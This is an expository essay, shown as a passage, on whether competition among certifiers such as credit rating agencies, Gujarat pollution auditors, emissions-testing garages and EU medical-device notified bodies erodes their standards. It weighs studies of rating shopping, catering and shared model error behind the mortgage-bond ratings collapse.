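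Shopping is an unlikely explanation, since S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but could not avoid being rated by the other two. Bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, as one would expect if issuers went to Fitch when dissatisfied with the others. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that had made accuracy worthwhile. Ratings rose more for firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a better rating. This fits the idea that agencies were giving clients more of what they wanted.

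One objection is that Fitch did not choose industries at random. Becker and Milbourn addressed several versions of it. They found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong, so Fitch hadn't simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. They also repeated the analysis using a share for each industry projected from Fitch's position in 1995, which later events could not have influenced.

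In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, however, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for industry characteristics that the data do not record directly. They concluded that competition had not inflated ratings. Leaving out such characteristics could mislead. For example, if an industry's business became steadier in a way that its accounts didn't show, its ratings would deservedly rise. If Fitch also found that industry easier to enter, Fitch's share would appear to have caused the rise.

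The rise in ratings was small, and only weakly significant in the most demanding test on firms, so it is not surprising that it depends on the choice of controls. Even if Bae and colleagues are right about the level of ratings, something must still explain why ratings predicted default so much less well where Fitch was strong. An unrecorded change in those industries could explain this too, but it would have to affect the ratings without making accounting figures any less useful.

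Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn. The United States is an awkward place to study the market power of S&P and Moody's because they already had over 90 per cent of the market, so a study by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and others used a global sample instead, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022). The study found that global agencies inflated corporate ratings more after losing market power, according to *market power and credit ratings globally and japan* (2023), a summary from HKUST, the researchers' university in Hong Kong. An agency can lose market power for reasons that also affect its ratings, so this doesn't fully answer the objection about causes, but it does make it less likely that the American result is peculiar to a few industries.

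### A stricter newcomer and more lenient testers

Insurance provides the main example of a newcomer with higher standards. A.M. Best had long been the only agency rating US insurers' financial strength when S&P entered the market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) found that an insurer had to be financially stronger to get a given grade from S&P than to get the similar grade from A.M. Best. The insurers that chose to get an S&P rating as well were stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade.

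Their explanation is that a monopoly agency gives the same grade to insurers of quite different quality. Suppose one grade covers insurers with between a 1 and a 3 per cent chance of failing. Customers who see only the grade treat them all as average, which is unfair to the safest. Those insurers will pay for a second rating that separates them from the rest, but only if the second agency is strict enough to refuse it to the others, so S&P could win clients by being strict.

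This evidence is about the newcomer's standards, whereas Becker and Milbourn studied the established agencies. It shows that competition gave customers more information about insurers, but it does not show that A.M. Best became stricter in response.

Vehicle emissions tests produced the opposite result. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests, and a driver whose car fails can take it to another garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a direct reason to be lenient. New garages appeared to use lenient tests to attract customers.

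The state restricted what the garages charged, so they could not compete freely on price, and a lenient test was one of the few things they could offer that a rival might not. Areas with many garages may differ from others in ways that affect pass rates, so the link between competition and passes does not by itself prove that competition caused leniency. The case is much more persuasive because garages also lost customers whose cars they failed, which is the pressure that the pessimistic view predicts.

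### What a newcomer can sell

A new certifier can attract two groups of clients. Good firms whose existing grade doesn't distinguish them from weaker ones want a stricter certifier, while firms that have just missed a grade or failed a test want a more lenient one. S&P found the first group among insurers, and New York's new garages served the second.

Which group is worth more to the newcomer depends on the people who rely on the certificate. Being strict is profitable only if they can tell the two certifiers apart and value the stricter one's approval more. An insurer's customers could see which agency had given which grade. But a driver needs only a valid pass, and one from a strict garage is no more useful than one from a lenient garage. The form of the certificate also matters, because nobody can tell from a pass which cars passed easily. An investor whose rules require an investment-grade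 rating from any recognised agency is more like the driver than the insurer's customer.

The effect of a new certifier also depends on whether clients use its opinion alongside the existing one or instead of it. The insurers that hired S&P gave their customers a second opinion to compare with the first, whereas a driver who changes garage leaves only one result that counts. But adding opinions doesn't guarantee high standards. US corporate issuers could not remove their S&P and Moody's ratings when Fitch grew, yet on Becker and Milbourn's evidence those ratings still became less accurate.

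The time it takes for mistakes to become visible may help to explain that. Agencies often rate a corporate bond ten or even twenty years before it matures, so a careless agency can keep its reputation for a long time. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with research finding that competition improved the forecasts of stock analysts, which investors can check within months. Evidence from South Korea, where several agencies supply financial institutions with estimated values for bonds, is consistent with this. Aobdia and colleagues, in *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting*, found that the estimates became more biased upwards after another agency entered. The bias was greater for bonds that did not trade, which had no market price to expose an inflated estimate.

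Stock analysts also differ from rating agencies in that the investors who use their forecasts pay for them indirectly. According to Bizzotto's summary of work by Han Xia, the established agencies' ratings became stricter and responded more to new information when Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to compete with them in corporate ratings. The difference in who pays may also explain this change.

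A regulator can make leniency less profitable even when issuers still pay for their ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt, where the Canadian agency DBRS competed with larger rivals. The paper presents evidence that DBRS rated relatively leniently to gain market share, but that increased regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings for this purpose.

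## The case for changing who appoints and pays the certifier

In markets with few certifiers or many, the client usually chooses one, pays it and can drop it. Some economists and legislators argue that these powers affect standards more than the number of certifiers does. Without them, a client could not reward a certifier for being lenient. Proposals differ over which of these powers to remove.

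### Paying before the verdict and publishing every verdict

The smallest change is to pay the certifier before it reaches a result. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three largest rating agencies that issuers would pay them upfront for analysing a security, whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues examined this plan in their model, where an agency inflates a rating if the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. In the model, an agency that already has its fee tells the truth, because it gains nothing by calling a bad investment good and still risks exposure.

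But upfront payment doesn't stop issuers from hiding ratings. In the earlier example, where one honest agency thinks an AAA tranche needs 18 per cent credit enhancement and another thinks 22, the issuer can pay both and publish only the 18. Compulsory publication alone would still give the second agency a reason to please the issuer by announcing 18 too. With both measures, investors see 18 and 22 and can take the average. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend the two together.

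In the model, the combination leads issuers to hire only one agency. Issuers value a second rating mainly as another chance of a good result, so they have little reason to buy one if they must publish it even when it is bad. Investors then get one opinion instead of two, but the total benefit is still greater than when issuers can shop between two honest agencies. Publication rules may also be hard to enforce, because an issuer can informally ask an agency what rating to expect before hiring it.

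Upfront payment also leaves the issuer free to choose a different agency for its next security. Bolton and colleagues accept that repeated dealings could bring back the pressure to inflate ratings. In the earlier example, inflating a rating carried an expected loss of $2.7 million. If the agency would lose $4 million in profits from the client's later deals by being honest, it would still do better by inflating, even though its fee for the current rating is already paid. Agencies did depend on repeat clients before the financial crisis. In an SEC sample that the paper cites, 12 arrangers, the firms that put deals together, accounted for 80 per cent of subprime mortgage deals.

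An agency that receives the same fee whatever it reports has no reason to lie, but it also has little reason to work hard. If analysis is costly and nobody can check how much the agency does, an agency in the model does as little as possible. Its ratings become no better than a coin toss, and issuers stop hiring it. Bolton and colleagues think even this collapse could be better than a market full of inflated ratings. The problem is smaller if accuracy depends mainly on methods the agency developed before anyone paid it. Otherwise, payment reform needs a way to check the certifier's work.

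### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on such a reform comes from an experiment with pollution auditors that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have an auditor measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do this.

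The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

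The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 of them under the existing rules and put 233 under new ones, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
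3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's, to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

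Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants audited under the existing rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent were. Auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
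| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore prevented about 80 per cent of the false reports, though some clustering remained. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones. Neither the number of auditors in the market nor better auditors choosing to join the scheme can explain that difference. The experiment shows that the rules can change a certifier's honesty while the number of certifiers stays the same, but it didn't test the effect of changing the number instead.

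Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the existing rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

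The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the reading was no more than one and a half times the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear these penalties.

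Random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later, and auditors under the new rules then began to report markedly more pollution, compared with the earlier trend and the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but it began at every plant under the new rules at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the increase.

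The measures may also work only in combination. Duflo and colleagues argue that if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings. So the results support the whole package, but a regulator can't safely rely on them to adopt only the cheapest part.

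Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the costs include only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Financial auditors would probably need assignments longer than one year, since learning a company's books takes time.

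The reform would be harder to apply to credit ratings. A college can repeat a pollution reading within days, whereas nobody can directly measure whether a bond's chance of default over ten years is 1 per cent or 2. A second agency could redo the analysis, but if the two agencies disagreed, it might take years to find out which was right.

### Making investors pay

Another way to remove the issuer's influence is to charge the people who use the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Agencies with different methods would disagree anyway, but there is no obvious reason why that disagreement would grow with the business at stake, so the study is fairly good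 evidence that payment influences ratings. It also fits Xia's finding, mentioned earlier, that the established agencies became stricter when the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to compete with them.

Free riding makes it hard for investor-paid agencies to earn enough to replace issuer-paid ones. A rating is useful to anyone who learns it, so each investor would rather let someone else pay. An agency can charge for its ratings if it keeps them from non-subscribers, but then the wider market cannot use them. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) put the share of outstanding structured finance ratings held by Egan-Jones, for example, at 0.00 per cent. Free riding may not fully explain this, since issuers also had little reason to help an agency they could not choose.

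Bolton and colleagues consider paying for ratings with a tax on securities transactions, which could overcome free riding by making all investors contribute. In principle, this could work as well as upfront fees with compulsory publication. But the government would have to set the tax, monitor the agencies, punish inflated ratings and decide how many agencies to pay. Bolton and colleagues suspect that this would cost more than it was worth.

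### The Franken amendment

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a reform that would have kept issuers paying for ratings of structured finance but taken away their choice of agency. Senator Al Franken was its main proponent. An issuer that wanted a rating would have to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, which would choose the agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation, without considering the issuer's preference. The SEC would appoint the board's first members, and investor representatives would hold a majority. The board would evaluate every agency at least once a year and could give more work to those that performed well. Agencies would set their own fees unless the board decided that fees needed regulation.

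The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, was weaker. Its section 939F ordered the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC would have to adopt the Senate's version unless it found that an alternative would serve investors and the public better. The wording left unclear whether the SEC had to act at all. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary, says that the SEC must introduce assignment unless it finds a better alternative. The rating agency DBRS argued in comments to the SEC that the duty arises only if the SEC first decides that such a system is needed.

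The SEC's staff reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform urged the SEC to explore more sweeping reforms that would deal directly with the conflicts of interest. The staff published their study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012, about five months after the legal deadline. The commissioners expressed no view on its findings.

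According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study considered whether the SEC should create an assignment system, find other ways of paying agencies for accuracy, or modify an existing programme that lets agencies that the issuer has not hired see information about a deal. The study did not choose among these options but recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. Issuers of structured securities still choose their own agencies.

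Critics of assignment worry that agencies would have less reason to excel if the board guaranteed them work. In its request for comments, the SEC asked whether a qualified agency would receive its share of deals just because it had the capacity to rate them. It also asked whether issuers choose agencies partly for their expertise or their credibility with investors, qualities a lottery would ignore. Supporters can reply that the board would first have to judge an agency competent to rate a particular type of security, and could then reward good performance. The results of paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat make this reply more plausible. But rating mistakes are slow to appear, so the board could spend years rewarding the wrong agencies.

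Another objection is that a board that decides who gets the work has political power over the agencies. The SEC asked whether political influence might lead the agencies to consider things other than credit risk. A lottery would leave the board little discretion to abuse, but rewarding good performance requires discretion, so a board that did more to encourage accuracy would also be more worth influencing. The investors' majority on the board is only a partial safeguard, because some investors, such as insurers that want to hold less capital, gain from generous ratings.

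Assignment could also confuse people about who is responsible for a bad rating. If a public body chose the agency, investors might check less carefully before buying, and those who lost money might blame the government or expect compensation. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study this risk, along with possible constitutional problems. But the board would choose the agency without approving its rating, so the law could leave liability with the agency. Agencies might then object to bearing the risk of deals they hadn't sought, though the Senate's version let them refuse an assignment if they explained why in writing.

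Shopping could continue even with a board, since an issuer could still hire other agencies after obtaining its assigned rating. Investors would have at least one rating that the issuer had not selected to compare with the others. That would help investors who want an accurate rating, but it would help much less if the rules on their capital or permitted investments let them rely on a more generous one.

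## Mortgage-bond ratings before 2008: shopping, leniency or shared error

Taking away issuers' choice of agency would have prevented the collapse of mortgage ratings in 2007 and 2008 only if the cause was shopping or catering, which both depend on that choice. But the agencies may all have made the same mistake about house prices, in which case it hardly mattered which one an issuer hired.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) counted 36,346 structured finance tranches that Moody's downgraded between January 2007 and September 2008. Nearly a third had been rated AAA. The average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, compared with 1.8 for corporate bonds in the 2001–2002 recession.

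Securities backed by home loans accounted for over 60 per cent of the downgrades. Many of the loans were subprime, made to borrowers with weak credit records. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, most subprime loans had ended up in mortgage bonds, most of which had investment-grade ratings. Tranches of these bonds then went into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). By February 2009 financial institutions had written down $520 billion, 42 per cent of it on CDOs that held other structured securities.

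### Lost deals and eased criteria

The agencies' emails show that some staff worried about losing clients. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published many of these emails in its 2011 report on the crisis, known as the Levin-Coburn report. In one from 2004, an S&P manager arranged a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs backed by property assets because of the threat of losing deals. In another that year, an S&P employee reported that the agency had lost a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P required much more credit enhancement.

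Former managers at Moody's described similar pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated CDOs of structured securities, said he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said that underwriters, the banks that arrange and sell the securities, threatened to drop an agency to gain leverage on whatever issue concerned them.

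A deal that moves to a more lenient agency is evidence of shopping, even if the stricter agency doesn't change its standards. A meeting to ease criteria because of lost deals is evidence of pressure to cater to issuers. Neither shows how often such things happened or how much they changed ratings. The SEC examined more than two million emails, and S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers.

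### Whether one rating was worse than two

If agencies rate honestly but issuers shop among them, tranches with one rating should do worse than tranches with two. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches held as collateral by 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. Most of the tranches were mortgage bonds or securities backed by home equity loans. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13 per cent of tranches with one rating, 16 per cent of those with two and 22 per cent of those with three. These raw figures are the opposite of what shopping predicts, but single ratings were more common among tranches issued in 2004 and 2005, before the worst loans. When Benmelech and Dlugosz allowed for the year and type of security, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than tranches with three.

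For tranches initially rated AAA, the gap was 13.8 points. The gap between tranches with one rating and those with two was smaller and not statistically significant.

S&P issued about 70 per cent of the single ratings, and tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded. S&P's approach to CDOs backed by corporate debt shows how this could happen. The agency assumed that defaults by companies in different industries were uncorrelated, which let issuers reach AAA with less credit enhancement. In December 2005, after changing its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Fourteen of those deals had ratings from S&P alone, and Mark Adelson of Nomura Securities thought this probably reflected shopping. The episode suggests that issuers sought out a lenient agency, but not that S&P was lenient to please them, because it may have believed its assumption.

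Griffin and colleagues found the opposite in 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA debt. They compared deals that both Moody's and S&P had rated with deals that only one of them had rated. One measure of failure was an event of default, meaning that a deal broke a condition in its prospectus, for example by missing an interest payment. Adjusted for the year, the type of collateral and the interest rate investors had demanded, the odds of an event of default were 0.37 times as high for deals with one rating as for deals with both. The gap appeared mainly in deals from 2006 and 2007. Up to 2005, deals with both ratings had done about as well or slightly better.

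| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities tested | Tranches that CDOs bought | AAA tranches that CDOs issued |
| Outcome | Downgrades by January 2008 | Downgrades by June 2010, and events of default |
| Meaning of "one rating" | One of Moody's, S&P and Fitch | Moody's or S&P but not both, with or without Fitch |
| Share with one rating | 6% of tranches | 11% of deals |
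| Worse performance | One rating | Two ratings |

The studies conflict partly because they tested different securities. But when Griffin and colleagues repeated their test on only the CDOs that held structured securities, deals with two ratings still did worse, so the mix of CDOs in their sample doesn't explain the conflict. The dates may explain some of it, because Benmelech and Dlugosz's data stop before many of the worst downgrades. Single ratings were unusual in both samples, and the few issuers that used them may have differed from the rest in ways neither study recorded.

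Both results could still be right. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 14 per cent of residential mortgage bonds had a single rating, but only 1 per cent of CDO tranches did. Mortgage-bond issuers may sometimes have settled for a rating from one lenient agency after a different agency had refused, whereas nearly every CDO could get two AAA ratings. Griffin and colleagues suggest that CDO issuers may have pushed to get two ratings for their marginal deals, or aimed deals with two ratings at less sophisticated investors. Either practice would make two ratings a sign of a weaker CDO.

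These comparisons show little about why an agency gave a rating. The only agency rating a deal might have inflated its rating to win the work, and two honest agencies might have overrated the same deal by mistake. Comparing an agency's rating with its own analysis gives better evidence of catering.

### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA share that S&P's model supported with the share S&P allowed, for 916 CDOs. The model estimated how much of a pool could default in an extremely unfavourable scenario. If that share was 30 per cent, the other 70 per cent could be AAA. If S&P let the issuer sell 80 per cent as AAA, Griffin and Tang called the extra 10 percentage points an adjustment.

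S&P often adjusted the AAA share upward. In an earlier version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that 84 per cent of adjustments were positive and that they added an average of 12.1 percentage points of AAA debt. The adjustments were largest where the model was strictest. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the least AAA debt, it supported 42.6 per cent on average, but S&P allowed 69.4 per cent. In the fifth where the model supported the most, S&P made almost no adjustment and the AAA share was 85.3 per cent. The adjustments therefore made risky and safe pools look more alike.

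S&P also appears not to have followed its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. The 2009 version put the effect at another 2.7 points of AAA debt. Griffin and Tang calculated that, after allowing for both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

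An agency can have good reasons to depart from a model. S&P's main model covered defaults in the pool but not the deal's cash flows, such as surplus interest from the loans, which can also protect investors. Griffin and Tang found that insurance, extra collateral and the manager's experience could not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, which makes it harder to believe that S&P was using good information missing from its model.

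Even so, S&P may have been aiming for a customary size of AAA tranche rather than responding to a threat from a particular client. To examine this, Griffin and colleagues collected S&P's and Moody's assumptions for 716 CDOs. For the same pools, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by an average of 30 per cent, and their estimates of default correlation, the tendency of loans to default together, differed by 57 per cent. When the researchers put each agency's assumptions into S&P's model, the AAA tranche it allowed differed by an average of 6 per cent of the deal. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63 per cent of cases, yet the two agencies almost always approved the same AAA tranche.

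Upward adjustments closed much of the gap between the two agencies' model results. When S&P's model allowed 10 points less AAA than Moody's, S&P added about 7 points beyond its own result. When Moody's model was stricter by the same amount, Moody's added about 3.5 points. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but the investment bank could tell one agency the other's preliminary rating.

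Part of this relationship is arithmetical. Suppose every AAA tranche is 80 per cent of its deal. If S&P's model is unusually strict about one pool, its result will be further from Moody's and S&P will need a larger adjustment to reach 80 per cent, even if it ignores Moody's. The estimates above allow for the strictness of S&P's model, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

S&P also tended to adjust less, or even downwards, when Moody's model was the stricter one, and fear of losing the deal cannot explain that. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often sized the AAA tranche to fit Moody's model and then took the deal to S&P. On average, the actual tranche was closer to Moody's model (6.5 points away) than to S&P's (8.4 points). An S&P adjustment that was larger by one standard deviation raised the odds of a later downgrade by 93 per cent, compared with 32 to 42 per cent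 for Moody's. S&P's adjustments should not have predicted downgrades if they reflected information outside its model that happened to support Moody's view.

After the crisis began, the agencies' ratings moved back towards their original disagreements. S&P downgraded a CDO further than Moody's did if it had initially considered the collateral riskier than Moody's had. An earlier study by Griffin and Tang, also cited by Griffin and colleagues, found that the S&P staff who rated new deals, and who alone had to win them, used more favourable assumptions than the staff who monitored existing ones. An honest error common to the whole agency would not produce this difference, although monitoring staff may also have had newer information.

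### Large issuers and commercial mortgages

If agencies cater to issuers, they should favour large ones, which bring them more business. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared mortgage securities sold by large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006, excluding those from government-sponsored enterprises. Large issuers could sell a greater share of each deal as AAA. When the market fell, their AAA and lower tranches both lost more value than those of small issuers, and the difference was concentrated in securities issued between 2004 and 2006.

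A mistaken forecast of national house prices should have affected large and small issuers alike, so it cannot easily explain this pattern. Agencies may have given large issuers credit in good faith for experience or a good record, but the fall in prices suggests they gave too much. Large issuers' loans may also have been riskier than the agencies recognised. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that investors had demanded higher yields on large issuers' deals, so at least some buyers had noticed the extra risk.

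Outside the housing market, Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, studied commercial mortgage-backed securities from 2002 to 2007. They estimated how likely each issuer was to hire Fitch for each deal and measured Fitch's share of the whole market. After controlling for the deal's characteristics, they found that AAA tranches had less credit enhancement when either figure was higher. This resembles the disputed finding that corporate ratings rose as Fitch grew, but Fitch's chance of winning each deal is a closer measure of competition.

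This could come from shopping or catering. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, tried to distinguish the two by treating the market as a kind of auction. Each agency's bid is the standard it sets for a AAA rating, and a more lenient bid is more likely to win. Catering is the gap between an agency's bid and the standard it thinks the deal needs.

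Chu could observe only the agencies' bids, and had to infer their honest standards from a theory of how agencies bid. *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* (2019), a later study of commercial mortgage ratings, also adapted an auction model. It found that ratings were substantially distorted in issuers' favour before the crisis and less so afterwards. Such estimates are reliable only if the agencies behaved roughly as the theory assumes.

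### Errors that all the agencies shared

Agencies can give disastrous ratings without any pressure from issuers if they underestimate how many loans will default together. In a simple model that Benmelech and Dlugosz set out, every loan in a large pool has the same chance of default, p, but p depends on the state of the economy. The correlation between any two loans' defaults is then

ρ = (average of p² − (average of p)²) / (average of p × (1 − average of p)).

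Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of normal times, when p is 5 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a housing slump, when p is 55 per cent. The average chance of default is 10 per cent, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.25. If lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, the pool loses 2.5 per cent in normal times and 27.5 per cent in a slump. A AAA tranche with 20 per cent credit enhancement therefore has a one in ten chance of losing money. An agency that got the average chance of default right but assumed no correlation would expect losses to be close to 5 per cent and think the tranche almost perfectly safe.

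The same mistake is much worse in a CDO. Suppose a CDO buys a middle tranche from each of 100 such pools, and each tranche bears its pool's losses between 8 and 20 per cent. A slump wipes out any tranche whose pool it hits. If slumps hit the pools independently, the chance of losing more than 20 of the 100 tranches is less than one in a thousand, so 20 per cent enhancement seems ample for a AAA rating. If one national slump hits every pool, the CDO has a one in ten chance of losing everything, including its AAA tranche.

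Real CDOs were exposed to this risk. In the 534 that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, securities backed by home loans made up an average of 70 per cent of the pool, and tranches of other CDOs made up another 19 per cent. About three-quarters of the collateral dated from 2005 and 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz consider it well established that the rating models failed to account properly for house prices falling together across the country.

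Loan quality was also getting worse. Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery, in a 2010 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that rating standards for residential mortgage bonds deteriorated between 2005 and 2007 and that agencies failed to take simple information into account. Other studies found that lenders had screened borrowers carelessly and that sellers had misrepresented the quality of loans. An agency misled by false data could overrate a bond without catering to anyone, but it would still be at fault for ignoring warning signs it could see.

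Shared error can also depend on competition. Benmelech and Dlugosz think pressure from rivals may have led each agency to build a model that produced high ratings at low cost. In 2004, Moody's changed its method for CDOs of structured securities, saying it wanted to capture the risk of pools concentrated in mortgage bonds. Arturo Cifuentes, a specialist in structured finance, told a Senate committee in 2008 that the new assumptions seemed more relaxed than the old ones, though he called this observation "by no means conclusive". If he was right, Moody's may have made an honest mistake or chosen assumptions that would keep its clients.

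### How much each cause explains

Shopping for a single lenient rating can explain only a small part of the collapse. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 1,858 tranches had one rating. If shopping made each of them 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, it caused about 113 of the 4,938 downgrades, or 2 per cent. This estimate leaves out issuers who hired two agencies and rejected a stricter third. But among CDOs, 85 per cent of AAA debt had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, so most issuers had not avoided either of the two largest agencies.

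Catering probably mattered more, although its size is uncertain. Griffin and colleagues' estimate implies that S&P would have added about 4 points of AAA debt to a deal when its model was 6 points stricter than Moody's, which was a typical gap. The average adjustment in Griffin and Tang's sample was three times as large. The rest might reflect a general wish to please issuers, the custom of making AAA tranches about the same size, or legitimate features of the deals.

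Even the whole adjustment seems too small to explain the losses on CDOs full of mortgage bonds. In September 2008 an index of A-rated mortgage bonds from the second half of 2006 stood at 8.54, where 100 is full value, and the index of BBB-rated bonds stood at 5.35. Prices in a panic can exaggerate eventual losses, but a CDO whose pool had lost anywhere near that much would have defaulted on its AAA tranche even with another 12 points of credit enhancement.

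Comparing markets also suggests that errors about housing determined the scale of the collapse. Issuers of commercial mortgage securities could choose their agencies too, and competition there appears to have lowered standards. Yet these securities accounted for only about 1 per cent of Moody's structured finance downgrades in 2007 and 2008. Some of their losses may have come later.

The statistical studies are poorly suited to measuring shared error because they compare deals from the same year, and a mistake that inflated every rating that year would not show up in the comparison. They can show that large issuers received better ratings than small ones, or that S&P moved towards Moody's, but not how inaccurate both agencies' ratings were. They also cannot distinguish an agency that relaxed its assumptions for every client to protect its market share from one that honestly misjudged the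 housing market.

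## Medical devices before 2017: did notified bodies compete on leniency

Notified bodies kept their refusals and the evidence behind their approvals confidential, so the best-known test of their leniency is an undercover investigation by journalists. Economists studying credit rating agencies, by contrast, could use thousands of published mortgage-bond ratings.

### More than 70 bodies and uneven supervision

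Before the 2017 regulations, EU directives from the 1990s governed medical devices as part of a wider effort to remove technical barriers to trade. Frankel and Galland's *Market, regulation, market, regulation* describes how the EU did this by creating a market for conformity assessment and then regulating it.

The directives gave member states only very general criteria for designating notified bodies. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, said in a 2012 statement, *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants*, that the number of bodies had almost doubled since the system began, as more countries joined the EU. *Notified bodies dropping like flies?*, a trade-press report (Maxwell, 2013), counted 75 under the main directive in October 2013. Germany had 14, Italy nine and France only one, while Slovakia, a far smaller country than France, had four. Some could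 assess only a narrow range of products, but a manufacturer could go to any body that covered its type of device.

The European Commission (2007) listed the "uneven level" of notified bodies' services among the problems with EU product rules in general. It looked more closely at medical devices after the French company PIP was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) describes significant differences in how states designated and monitored notified bodies, and in how thoroughly the bodies checked manufacturers' clinical evidence. The bodies acknowledged these differences, which the Commission thought could distort competition between them.

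Such differences don't prove that notified bodies competed on leniency. Proving it would also require evidence that lenient bodies won clients because they were lenient, or that strict ones relaxed their standards to compete.

### The fictitious hip

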